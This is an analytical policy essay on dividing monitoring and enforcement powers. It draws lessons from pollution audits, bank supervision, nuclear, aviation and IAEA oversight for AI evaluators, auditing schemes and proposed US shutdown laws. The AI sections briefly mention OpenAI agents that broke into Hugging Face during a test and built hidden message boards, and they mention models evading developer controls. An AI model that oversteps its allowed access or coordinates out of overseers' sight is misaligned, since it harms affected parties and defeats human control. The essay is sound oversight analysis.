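Factories under the new system cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the average reduction fell to 0.11.

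The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from accurate reports. The board threatened closure or ordered disconnection in over 70 percent of cases when a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent when it exceeded it by less than half. Better monitoring changed what factories did mainly where they expected the enforcer to act.

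Duflo and colleagues could not measure how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system received all the parts together. Testing them separately would have required a larger sample. The parts also reinforce one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of an honest audit.

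The pay for accuracy began a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some evidence about its effect. When it started, reported pollution under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But every auditor in the system became eligible at once, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform costs about $1,300 per factory and brings $7,300 in benefits. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

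The trial does not show whether separate monitors and enforcers work better than a single body, because both systems separated them. It does show that, despite formal separation, the evidence was very unreliable while factories controlled their auditors. The back-checks also created the kind of uncertainty that formal models of separated regulators rely on, since an auditor could not know whether someone else would report the truth.

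### When the enforcer chooses where to look

A second trial in Gujarat gives some support to combining the two functions. The pollution board also inspects factories itself and can punish what it finds. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) roughly doubled these inspections at randomly chosen factories and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. In the trial, 481 of the 960 factories received extra inspections, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial.

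When the board was free to choose, it visited half of the factories less than once a year but might make ten visits to those likely to pollute the most. Duflo and colleagues estimated from a simulation that inspections chosen by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Officials had learned which factories to inspect by dealing with them and punishing them. A separate monitor would need some way to get that knowledge. The board still had poor information about how much each factory polluted, so better monitoring would have helped it too.

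Random selection worked well for assigning auditors to factories but badly for choosing which factories to inspect. For AI, this suggests that a neutral body could assign evaluators at random, while experienced investigators choose which models and logs to examine most closely.

Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response to the first trial, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's new national rules assign environmental auditors at random and forbid them to audit projects in which they have a personal or financial interest. Mongabay India adds that companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave payment to later government guidelines. The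 national scheme may therefore not pay auditors from a central pool.

In 2025, the Indian government reported that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant. Auditors can fill some of the gap in monitoring, but they cannot punish anyone. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of Bihar's board, told Mongabay India that the authorities would still have to act on the auditors' findings. The boards often rely on other bodies to close a plant or collect compensation, which can cause delays.

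### Powerful bank supervisors and public disclosure

Banking offers a comparison between one powerful overseer and many weaker ones. *Bank Supervision and Corruption in Lending* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2005; working paper for an article published in 2006) used a 1999 survey in which more than 2,500 firms in 37 countries reported whether corrupt bank officials were an obstacle to their business. About 65 percent said they were not, while 8 percent called them a major obstacle.

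The economists built two indices of bank supervision. One measured the official supervisor's legal powers, such as replacing a bank's managers, stopping its dividends or overriding its shareholders. The other measured how far the law helped private investors and depositors watch banks, for example by requiring outside audits and consolidated accounts, and by making directors legally liable for false information. This second index was also higher where there was no deposit insurance, because people whose savings are at risk have more reason to watch their bank.

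Firms reported more corruption in countries with powerful bank supervisors and less in countries with strong disclosure. In the statistical model, moving a country from the 25th to the 75th percentile of supervisory power raised the chance that a firm called corruption a major obstacle from 6.8 to 9.2 percent. The same move on the disclosure index lowered it from 11.1 to 4.9 percent. One explanation is that officials who can discipline banks may use that power to direct loans to political allies. Private creditors are harder to capture than a single agency because there are many of them.

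This does not show that weakening a supervisor would reduce corruption, because countries with powerful bank supervisors also tended to have weaker courts, less effective governments and more corruption in general. When Beck and colleagues controlled for any one of these factors, the harmful effect of supervisory power was no longer statistically significant, though it did not become beneficial. Disclosure was still associated with less corruption, but reliably only in the 22 countries with the strongest rule of law, where creditors who discover misconduct are more likely to find a court that will help them.

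The economists also tried to isolate the effect of supervision by using a country's latitude, ethnic diversity and years of independence to predict its banking rules. The method works only if these characteristics affect corrupt lending solely through bank supervision. This is hard to believe, because they could also have shaped a country's courts, civil service and politics. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because its thousands of firms fall under only 37 national systems of supervision.

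Legal powers can also be a poor guide to practice. Singapore had the least powerful supervisor in the sample and the United States had one of the most powerful, yet neither is an obvious example of corrupt banking. An earlier version of the study, covering 49 countries, found that powerful supervision did less harm if the agency was independent of both the government and the banks. As in Gujarat, independence seems to matter more than the formal division of tasks. But Beck and colleagues based this finding on comparisons between countries too, so it has the same weakness as evidence of cause.

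Disclosure also relied on state action, because governments forced banks to publish their accounts and made directors liable for errors. Under a similar law for AI, the state would compel developers to reveal evidence, and many others would be free to interpret it.

### More evidence from banks

Official supervision seems to prevent bank failures, which are a different problem from corruption in lending. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) studied a reduction in supervision that was unrelated to the condition of the banks. The affected institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and became more likely to fail. Otherwise similar institutions under a different supervisor did not change this way, which makes it more likely that the reduction in supervision was the cause.

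Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, summarises several studies with similar results. Banks that receive more supervisory attention tend to have steadier incomes and smaller loan losses, and most studies that measured profitability found no reduction. Kandrac and Schlusche worked for the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks and so has an interest in the conclusion. The natural experiment is still stronger evidence about cause than the comparison of countries.

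Two supervisors can also apply the same rules differently. In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* compares their ratings of the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who reversed some of these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Because the schedule determined who examined a bank and when, the difference is unlikely to come from federal supervisors examining worse banks.

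A working paper for the same study, *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervisors, and that industry influence over regulators could explain part of the leniency. CSBS (2018), which represents state bank supervisors, rejects this conclusion. It points out that Washington Mutual, the largest US bank allowed to fail, had a federal charter, and that federal authorities took extraordinary steps to save other large banks. CSBS could not check the study's ratings because they are confidential. One failure does not refute a comparison of many banks, but it shows that federal supervisors could also be too lenient.

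These results partly support the view that the overseer's identity matters most, since different agencies reached different judgements under the same rules. They also show the value of a second opinion, because the rotation let federal examiners catch problems that state examiners had missed or tolerated. But the rotation also meant that one supervisor could undo the other's warning.

### Five institutional cases

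Institutional histories are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because nobody can observe what would have happened without the reform. They also cover different kinds of separation. Some governments separated safety officials from officials who promoted an industry, but let the safety officials keep the powers to both monitor and intervene.

| Case | What was separated | Who could monitor and intervene |
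|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power from 1975 | Promotion from safety regulation | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| US offshore drilling from 2011 | Leasing and revenue from safety | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement |
| US aviation from 1967 | Accident investigation from regulation | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Nuclear inspection under the IAEA | Inspection from enforcement | No single body |
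| UK banking from 1998 to 2013 | Bank supervision from emergency lending | Financial Services Authority, except for emergency loans |

### Nuclear power and offshore drilling

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought the first job weakened the second, and Congress abolished the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection, while research and development went to another agency. The NRC could also order a plant to shut down, as it did in 1987 after learning that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty.

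Separation from the promoters did not make the NRC consistently strict. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and confused the operators, who recovered in time. A similar fault in March 1979 led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that operators had not received a clear warning about the earlier event, and that the NRC sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

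Davis-Besse later had another failure. In 2001, NRC staff who suspected cracks in fittings on the reactor's lid drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of December. The owner wanted to wait for a refuelling stop in the spring, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to save the owner money had strongly influenced the delay, although the NRC's chairman disputed this. The NRC held both the evidence and the power to stop the plant, so no handover between organisations caused the delay. The inspector general, a separate reviewer, exposed the possible motive.

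The US Minerals Management Service had an even clearer conflict of interest. It leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs for safety. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. The interior secretary ordered the agency to be broken up the next month. By October 2011, separate bodies were handling leases, revenue and safety.

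The new safety bureau could inspect rigs and stop unsafe work, so this reform also kept monitoring and intervention together. The reform relieved the safety regulator of the duty to raise money but did not immediately supply better inspectors. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the bureau had made limited progress in fixing long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The bureau remained under the interior secretary, who also oversaw offshore leasing. The presidential commission on the spill had wanted the head of the safety agency to serve a fixed term, which would have given more protection from political pressure.

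### Aircraft accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US aircraft accidents but cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also certifies aircraft and inspects airlines. The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation in 1967. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's agencies, including the FAA.

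The division lets an investigator criticize a regulator without damaging her own employer. But the regulator can ignore her advice. After a fire in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet in 1988, the NTSB recommended fire detectors and extinguishers in such holds. The FAA rejected the idea as too expensive. In May 1996, a fire in a similar hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. The FAA then required the equipment.

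The FAA's slow response to a fault in the Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on one regulator's power to stop a system. After a crash in Indonesia killed 189 people in October 2018, the FAA's own analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the fault. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, European regulators followed a day later, and the FAA acted the day after that. Other countries did not need American permission to ground the aircraft, and their decisions put pressure on the FAA.

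### Nuclear inspectors and the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) comes closest to fully separating monitoring from enforcement. Its inspectors check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. If its board of 35 states finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, the board reports this to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto these measures.

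The handover can take years. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the revelation. North Korea's case was slower: the board referred it to the Council in 1993, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of the first North Korean nuclear test.

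An inspector with the power to punish would not necessarily have done better, because part of the delay came from diplomacy that might have succeeded. Few governments would have admitted such an inspector anyway. Separation also allowed the agency to contradict powerful states. On 7 March 2003, its director general told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later and found no such programme. The agency was right but could not restrain states that were ready to act without the Council.

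A monitor can also lose access because of what an enforcer does. In June 2025, the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iran accused the agency of helping to justify the attack and suspended cooperation with it. A country under inspection may see the separation between inspectors and enforcers as only formal.

### Northern Rock

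British banking provides the strongest case against dividing powers. From 1998, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks and could discipline them, but it could not rescue them. The Bank of England watched the financial system as a whole and could lend to a bank in trouble, while the Treasury was responsible for any use of public money.

Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze on 9 August 2007, it could no longer replace the loans it had taken out. The Financial Services Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury all knew of the problem by the middle of the month, but they spent weeks looking for a buyer and discussing support. On 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for emergency help. Customers queued to withdraw their savings in the first run on a British bank since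 the 1860s, and the panic eased only after the government guaranteed their deposits on 17 September. The House of Commons Treasury Committee later criticised the three authorities because nobody had clearly been in charge.

The division was only part of the problem, because the FSA had monitored Northern Rock badly long before the bank needed an emergency loan. The FSA's internal auditors found high staff turnover and too little contact with the bank, and the FSA had planned to wait three years between full assessments. If the Bank of England had supervised Northern Rock as inattentively, it might also have missed the danger. In that case, combining supervision and lending would have made the rescue faster but not prevented the need for one.

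Parliament gave the Bank of England new powers to take control of failing banks in 2009. In 2013, it abolished the Financial Services Authority (FSA) and moved the supervision of banks' financial soundness to the Bank. A separate Financial Conduct Authority became responsible for how firms treat customers, and a new committee at the Bank looked for risks across the financial system. The reforms concentrated the powers officials would need in a crisis at the Bank but gave other tasks to separate bodies.

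In March 2023, the Bank used its new powers when the American parent of Silicon Valley Bank UK collapsed. It consulted the Treasury and regulators and arranged a sale to HSBC for £1 within a weekend. Officials knew in advance who could order the sale. Silicon Valley Bank UK was much smaller than Northern Rock, however, and a willing buyer was available, so comparing the two cases overstates how much the new system improved on the old one.

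### When separation worked

A government usually reorganises oversight after a disaster, when companies and officials are already more careful. Very rare disasters are also unlikely to recur soon, whatever the government does. An improvement after a reform may therefore have little to do with the reform. The cases are more useful for finding where separation broke down than for judging whether reforms worked.

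Separation helped most when monitors could get evidence without permission from those they monitored. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, and airliners must carry recorders that usually survive a crash. The IAEA had much weaker rights in Iraq before 1991. Its inspectors mainly visited sites the government had declared, and they missed a secret weapons programme. The agency later drafted an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it.

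The enforcer also needs a reason to respond. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up because the board already punished extreme pollution. The transportation secretary, whose department includes the FAA, must answer NTSB recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. That duty did not prevent the ValuJet crash, but it left a public record of who had rejected the advice. The Security Council has no comparable duty to act on an IAEA finding.

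Someone must also be able to act before the monitors finish investigating. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. The NTSB took nearly 18 months to complete its investigation, then criticised both Boeing's and the FAA's oversight. The FAA could act quickly on incomplete evidence because the NTSB was responsible for the full explanation. Northern Rock's supervisors had no such arrangement for emergency loans.

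Even a body protected from industry and ministers needs someone to review its work. The NRC was separate from the agency that promoted nuclear power, yet it still delayed action at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Its inspector general could not reverse that decision but could make a similar one more likely to be noticed.

### How AI differs

An AI agent can do damage much faster than most regulators can investigate it. The Hugging Face break-in lasted four days, whereas an NTSB investigation of a major accident often takes a year or more, by which time a developer may have replaced the model involved. Slow, thorough investigations can still improve later models, but somebody else has to stop the current one. Handovers that took weeks, as at Northern Rock, or years, as at the Security Council, would be too slow to stop a running agent.

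Gujarat could hire engineering colleges to repeat auditors' measurements because many people knew how to test smoke and waste water. Far fewer people can investigate a frontier model, and many of them work for developers. Aviation offers a partial solution. The NTSB lets engineers from manufacturers and airlines help gather facts, but its own board decides the probable cause of an accident. AI investigators could likewise use a developer's staff without letting them write the conclusions, but the investigators would need enough expertise to notice what those staff left out.

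The developer's control of the evidence is the hardest difference to overcome. A pollution inspector can return to the same chimney, and aircraft investigators can take possession of the wreckage. An AI developer keeps the model and the logs on computers it owns or rents, and may change the model before anyone repeats a test. For a back-check, the developer would have to preserve the exact version the first evaluator tested, with the same tools and settings. The second evaluator would need the same access as the first, and the developer should not know in advance which results she will check.

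*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a central pool for AI evaluators like the one in Gujarat. Large developers might contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. This would stop a developer from dropping an assessor whose findings it disliked. But the developer could still give the assessor an outdated model or incomplete logs, so the proposal also calls for sufficient access and for penalties against companies that retaliate.

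Koivula and Tlaie also want to rotate assessors who work with a single company. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation alone would add little. Under its old system, an audit firm could not work at the same factory for more than three years in a row, and dishonest auditors could lose their licences. Auditors still misreported pollution on a large scale because the next factory could also choose whom to hire. Rotating AI evaluators would have the same weakness if each developer could choose the replacement.

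## Proposals to divide the powers between companies, evaluators and the state

Supporters of embedded evaluators want AI developers to have less control over the evidence about their own systems. Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company on behalf of an outside organisation, so they can read logs and question staff while a test is running instead of waiting for the company to send a report. Other proposals would license private auditors, put government testers inside companies or let a cloud provider cut off a dangerous training run.

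### Evaluators inside companies

Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the legislation would give the evaluators "employee-like access" and let the government block models that independent testing showed to be unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

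That wait would give evaluators time to review a model before it starts helping to build the next one. For example, a team that needs 75 days for its review could finish within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

When it is voluntary, embedding evaluators in a company changes only who observes and who judges. The company still decides whether to stop a system, carries out the decision and reviews it afterwards. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have pieced together the scattered warnings in June, but would still have had to persuade the company to stop the test.

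AI companies have no common rules on who pays embedded evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the present system with bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed, as Jefferson Public Radio reports. Her organisation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. The clearinghouse would end developers' control over evaluators' income, but whoever appointed its directors could gain similar control over every evaluator.

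Anthropic's draft bill is less strict about pay. It would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but a company could still replace an evaluator whose report it disliked. In the Gujarat trial, auditors became more honest under a system in which factories could no longer choose or pay them.

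How much access evaluators should get is also unsettled, because employees of the same company see very different things. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in 2026 asking companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. Several groups could check one another's work. But giving more people access to a model's weights or training methods also gives spies more people to bribe or deceive.

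The letter's signatories also want evaluators to keep full editorial control over what they publish. A company can reasonably insist on removing trade secrets and instructions for an attack, but it could use that power to remove embarrassing findings too. One remedy would be to mark every deletion in the published report and send the complete version to a regulator.

The hardest question is whether an embedded evaluator should be able to stop anything. Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators who found certain kinds of imminent risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted four days, so an evaluator could have met that deadline and still reported too late. Letting evaluators pause a test for a day or two while others reviewed the evidence would be faster. But it would also give companies a stronger reason to choose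 lenient evaluators, so how evaluators are paid and appointed would matter more.

Embedding evaluators in companies would require many more evaluators than exist now. Ten at each of five companies would make 50, more than METR's full-time staff. Evaluators who share an office with developers for months may also come to see risks as the developers do, or hope to work for the company. The dismissals at OpenAI may have made employees less willing to talk to evaluators.

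### *Frontier AI Auditing*

A more developed scheme relies on private auditors under public supervision. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define such auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have deep but secure access to confidential information. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many details secret and outsiders often need expert help to interpret the rest.

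The auditors would examine a whole company instead of one model at a time. They would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also study the models a company uses internally and how its managers make safety decisions. An auditor testing only the model could have missed the message boards that OpenAI's agents built.

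Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly vouch for a particular system. Every frontier developer should start here.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader study of the company. It is a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
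- AAL-3 takes still less on trust, but neither the technology nor the auditing organisations are ready for it.
- AAL-4 is also out of reach for now. At this level, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

A developer could therefore pass an honest audit at either level available today while hiding something serious. The label is useful because it warns investors and customers of that limit.

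Each audit finding would also list the conditions it depended on and lapse when they no longer held, because companies constantly change their models and software. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance at regular intervals, conduct extra reviews after a major release or incident, and use automated tools to detect faster changes.

The main argument for the scheme is that it relies on neither companies nor governments alone. Companies in many industries have a poor record of checking themselves, while governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do all the checking. Private auditors would compete for the work, supervised by a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation,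 and the government would have the final say on the non-profit's standards. Different organisations would thus hold the evidence, judge it and set the rules for judging it.

An audit report doesn't stop a model by itself, however. A board, a regulator, an insurer or a government buyer has to act on it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy. A developer with a bad report could then lose government sales, even if nobody had the power to halt its system.

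The spread of power also depends on how many auditors stay in business. Four firms audit most large listed companies, despite public supervision, and AI auditing has far fewer potential customers. A supervisor might hesitate to withdraw accreditation from one of only two firms able to do the work. The way auditors are paid is another weakness. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and developers, but they say other ways of paying auditors still need to be explored urgently. Several of them work for organisations that could win auditing contracts. Brundage works for AVERI, which wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

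### California's verification and registry laws

California has begun to set rules for evaluators but has not decided who must act on their findings. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for the independent verification organisations that would employ evaluators. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a registry of AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in 2026 and asked a group of experts to recommend whether evaluators should have to work inside the most advanced companies and what should count as an adequate audit.

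The two laws add to SB 53, which California passed in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes how SB 53 leaves frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. The paper argues that California still needs a stronger group of evaluators for these checks to work. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

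Companies and verification organisations would therefore observe the systems and judge the results. Neither standards nor a registry gives anyone the power to stop a model, so the developer still decides whether to stop it. The state can review the quality of the evaluators more easily than a developer's decision to ignore them.

The laws cost little compared with a new testing agency, but training the evaluators will be expensive. A thorough assessment might need experts in cybersecurity, privacy, mental health and physical safety, as well as people who understand a company's incentives. A registry could also make a weak evaluator look official. If a developer can choose any evaluator on the list, it may choose the most lenient, as bond sellers did with credit rating agencies.

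Supporters disagree about how much a legal duty would improve audits. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent companies from testing models merely to reassure the public. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations often do only the minimum when an assessment is done to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade them to change. The law can guarantee that tests are run, but assessors also need the freedom to investigate things they weren't asked to look for. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators publish their work so that others can judge how thorough it was.

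### A self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA

Another proposal would create an industry regulator like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers. Federal law requires most brokerage firms to join it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals from its members, who can then go to court.

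An AI version would give one private body most of the steps of oversight. Its inspectors would observe developers and judge what they found, its officers would order changes, and the developers would carry them out. A federal agency would review the rules and hear appeals. Oversight would be fast because one body would do most of it, and that body could pay higher salaries than a government agency can. Members' fees would fund it, so taxpayers would pay little.

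FINRA has thousands of members, so most of them could not damage it by withholding their fees or demanding gentler rules. Only about five companies build the most advanced AI models. If they funded a similar body for AI in equal shares, each would supply a fifth of its budget, and three acting together could threaten to withhold most of it. Compulsory fees, a board with a majority from outside the industry and public approval of the budget would weaken that threat, but the companies would still employ many of the experts the body needed.

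American courts may also limit how quickly a private body can act. In 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the firm would probably succeed in arguing that a private organisation could not put it out of business without government review. A two-day pause of one model might survive a challenge because it is much less drastic than expulsion, but an order that kept a company's main product off the market indefinitely would be more vulnerable.

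FINRA's record shows the risk of relying on it alone. After two large frauds came to light, it commissioned a review, which found that its inspectors had missed several chances to investigate the financier Allen Stanford. A supervising agency that sees only the private regulator's reports would probably overlook the same problems.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

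| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | House discussion draft of 2 December, with sponsors from both parties | Senate bill announced by Adam Schiff on 3 December | House bill of July, which Lori Trahan revised in November |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations with a federal licence |
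| What they test against | Safety standards set by the government | Conditions for approving a release | The developer's own safety framework |
| How the government blocks a model | The Commerce Secretary blocks its release or issues an emergency order | The regulator withholds approval | A court order in the June draft; an emergency shutdown power in the July bill |

The SAFE AI Act would move the most power to the state. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release if a model seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and keep a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against other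 people, so courts would review some decisions after harm had occurred.

This design removes the commercial tie between evaluator and developer, but it also puts observing, judging and issuing orders in one department, under a secretary the president can dismiss. CAISI is already moving closer to the White House, and an administration that favoured one company could order lenient tests for it and strict ones for its competitors. The department would also need far more than CAISI's current budget to keep a capable team in every frontier company.

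Under the MONITOR Act, private verifiers would test models, but companies could not sell a model until the regulator approved it. Delays would therefore keep both dangerous and useful models from the public. A shortage of officials would create a queue, and companies might lobby to move to the front. Because the verifiers' evidence would come from outside the government, officials would find it harder to invent or conceal a danger.

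The FRONTIER Act relies more on what developers say they will do. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that verifiers would assess whether a company's framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it. This avoids writing into law technical standards that might soon be obsolete. But a developer could have an excellent framework and ignore it, so verifiers would also have to check whether developers follow their frameworks.

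The July version sorts developers into three groups. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish reports and disclose serious incidents. A developer with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years also needs a safety framework and an annual audit. Only the largest developers, perhaps five companies, must retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), an under secretary would license the verifiers, and each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

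People who support independent oversight disagree about whether private verifiers or officials should run the tests. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for private verifiers because many of the necessary tests have yet to be invented. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argues that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Private verifiers seem better placed to develop new tests, and officials to run those that depend on secret intelligence. A law could use both, but each developer would then have to admit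 two sets of outsiders.

### Who can block a model, and when

The SAFE AI Act would create "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Commerce Secretary would receive this power almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, evaluators and binding standards might not arrive until July 2028. Until then, the secretary could stop a model without the independent evidence that the rest of the bill is meant to supply.

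The FRONTIER Act's power to block models grew stronger between its June and July drafts. The June draft let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to stop a model that a verifier had found too dangerous to release. The July draft contained an emergency shutdown power. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considers this power significantly stronger than the equivalent in Anthropic's draft and notes that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse such a power.

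Anthropic's draft divides the decision the most. Evaluators would report the danger, the Commerce Department would decide whether to act, and only a federal judge in Washington could suspend the model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

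Those conditions would have prevented an order like the one the department sent Anthropic in June, so Anthropic has an obvious interest in them. They might also have prevented any official from stopping OpenAI's agents, because a break-in at one software company would have been hard to present as a threat of that size. The draft would override some state laws, including some in California, while the three congressional bills would leave stronger state rules in place.

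These designs differ on when a company could contest a stop. In Anthropic's draft, a judge hears the evidence before the stop takes effect, while the SAFE AI Act would let the secretary act first. The bill's sponsors promise due process, and the Administrative Procedure Act normally lets companies challenge a federal agency's final decision in court, unless Congress says otherwise. But filing a lawsuit does not suspend an order, so a company might lose months of sales before it won. A temporary stop with later review would limit that loss.

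Other members of Congress would give the power to different agencies. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it, the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, and the break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model.

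Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law contains a similar deadline for CAISI, which could test a model but not block it. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a review restrains developers only as far as the agency can keep up with them.

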